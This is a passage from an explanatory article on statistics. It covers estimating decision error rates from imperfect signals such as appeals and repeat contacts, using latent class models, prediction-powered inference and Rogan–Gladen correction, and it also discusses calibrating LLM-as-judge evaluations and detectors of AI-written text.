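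Hui and Walter demonstrated the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. But these tests were far more accurate than any complaint signal, and the two groups had extremely different estimated infection rates, 3% and 72%.

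### Testing the assumptions on appeals and repeat contacts

The method assumes that the signals are independent among wrong decisions and among right ones. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Appeals and repeat contacts are not independent in this way. When a decision is wrong, a customer has to notice the error before doing either, and someone who has appealed may phone to ask about progress. An annoyed customer may also do both after a correct decision. A quick reversal may have the opposite effect, by removing the reason to phone.

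Suppose both signals appear together after 14% of wrong resolutions, instead of the 8% expected if they were independent, and everything else stays the same. The Hui–Walter equations then give error rates of 2.7% and 10.7%, about half the true rates. They also estimate the sensitivity of repeat contacts at 72%, when it is really 40%. This false solution fits the counts exactly, because six equations with six unknowns leave no spare information for checking it.

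The method's assumption that each signal has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in both groups is just as doubtful, because customers may not bother to object when a simple request goes wrong. If both signals were half as sensitive for simple tickets, the equations would put the error rate for those tickets at 0.9% instead of 5%. The estimate for complicated tickets would be much closer, at 18% instead of 20%. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where the estimated sensitivity was biased toward its value in the group with more disease.

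More signals provide spare information, but they don't reliably reveal dependence. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which were dependent on each other among people with the disease. Standard checks identified the dependent pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly suspected the other two tests 50–65% of the time. Assuming independence tended to make the dependent tests look more sensitive than they were, and the disease rarer than it was.

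Another option is to include the dependence in the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend this even when researchers aren't sure that any exists, because it reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. They had five tests, though, and a company with two signals doesn't have enough information to estimate the extra unknowns.

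Choosing signals and groups carefully helps more. For example, *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* combined a test for antibodies with one for the bacterium's DNA, and grouped cattle by the New Zealand island they lived on. Slote and Lee (2024) adapted the method to monitor machine-learning systems in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, replacing the two tests with two models. They note that the equations sometimes have no usable solution. When that happens, the analyst at least knows something is wrong, whereas dependent signals can produce a plausible but false answer.

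### Calibrating signals with reviewed cases

An organization can avoid most of these assumptions if it has reviewed a random sample of its decisions that includes cases without a signal. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the company's 10,000 tickets and find 20 errors among the 58 with a repeat contact and 30 among the other 942. Applying those shares to all 10,000 tickets gives an estimated 200 errors with a repeat contact and 300 without. If the reviewers had read only tickets with a repeat contact, they would have learned nothing about the 300. Walter (1999) notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers often face this problem because they usually confirm only positive results.

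In this example, the signals add nothing to the estimate, because the sample contains exactly the expected share of repeat contacts. A real sample will often contain too many or too few. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the signals to correct for that:

estimate = error rate in the sample + weight × (signal rate in the other cases − signal rate in the sample)

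Suppose the reviewers find 55 errors in 1,000 tickets, and 7% of those tickets have a repeat contact, compared with 5.7% of the rest. The sample probably contains more errors than usual too. The original method subtracts the full 1.3-point difference (a weight of 1), which lowers the estimated error rate from 5.5% to 4.2%. This overcorrects because most repeat contacts are false alarms. A later version uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.28 here, which gives 5.1%.

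*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the error rate from one signal's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples if the reviewed cases are a random subset. Its variance formulas give the following intervals for the ticket example, with 1,000 reviewed tickets and a true error rate of 5%. The row with two signals uses an extension of the same reasoning.

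| Method | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.0–9.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 3.3–6.7% |
| Reviewed tickets alone | 3.6–6.4% |
| Best weight, repeat contacts | 3.7–6.3% |
| Best weights, repeat contacts and appeals | 3.8–6.2% |

With the best weight, the 9,000 unreviewed tickets narrow the interval by only 5%, about as much as reviewing 110 more tickets would. Adding appeals raises this to 9%. With a weight of 1, the interval would be wider than if the company ignored the signals. A much better signal, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would narrow the interval by a third, to about 4.1–5.9%.

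Recent work on AI judges has found similarly small gains from weak signals. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried to use judges' scores to get a more precise estimate from a small sample of workers' ratings. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so even the best weighting could make the estimate only about 4% more precise. In practice, the results ranged from 4% more precise to 2% less. The paper also found that a calibrated judge can have almost no average error and still be useless, because a constant based on past ratings did about as well without the judge.

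The method's main advantage is that a poor signal doesn't bias the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ran about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find, and false positives stayed at the intended rate even when the judges were biased and noisy. But the paper cites research showing that when very few cases have been reviewed, the method can do worse than using those cases alone, and it requires at least 15 reviewed cases. That minimum would be far too low for rare errors. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no errors.

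### When a calibration expires

The intervals above depend on reviewing a sample of the same decisions whose error rate the company wants to know. If the company reuses an old calibration instead, it has to assume that some of the rates in it have not changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes this of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Another approach assumes it of the shares of signalled and unsignalled tickets that were wrong, which were 34% and 3.2% in the ticket example. The two approaches fail in different circumstances.

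| Change since the calibration | True error rate | Estimate from old sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Estimate from old shares of wrong tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as many errors | 10% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Everyone half as likely to make contact again | 5% | −3% | 4.1% |
| Twice as many errors, each half as likely to prompt contact | 10% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

The estimate based on the old shares barely rises when errors double, because it still counts only 3.2% of tickets without a signal as wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction accounts for the doubling but fails when customers' behavior changes, as in the earlier example of the hidden contact button. The last row could describe a new chatbot that sounds more convincing but has twice the error rate. Both estimates would fall slightly.

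A calibration can become invalid when the company updates its software, attracts different customers or changes how customers can complain. It also applies only to signals counted over the same observation window.

Fresh reviews reduce the problem but don't guarantee a good estimate when the signal is weak. Fiedler compared two AI models on biology questions, and sharing one calibration between them made the better model, Gemma 3, look much worse. Prediction-powered inference with separate reviewed cases for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 percentage points when the true lead was 4.8. Three of the four confidence intervals excluded the true figure.

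These methods can also be combined on a large scale. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the web pages available to automated crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran two imperfect detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and calibrated them with labeled texts. They left out a third detector because its errors were too closely correlated with those of one of the other two. Pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, helped them measure the detectors' false-alarm rates. Because those rates might have changed since then, the model allowed them to shift after 2022 and included the added uncertainty in its intervals.
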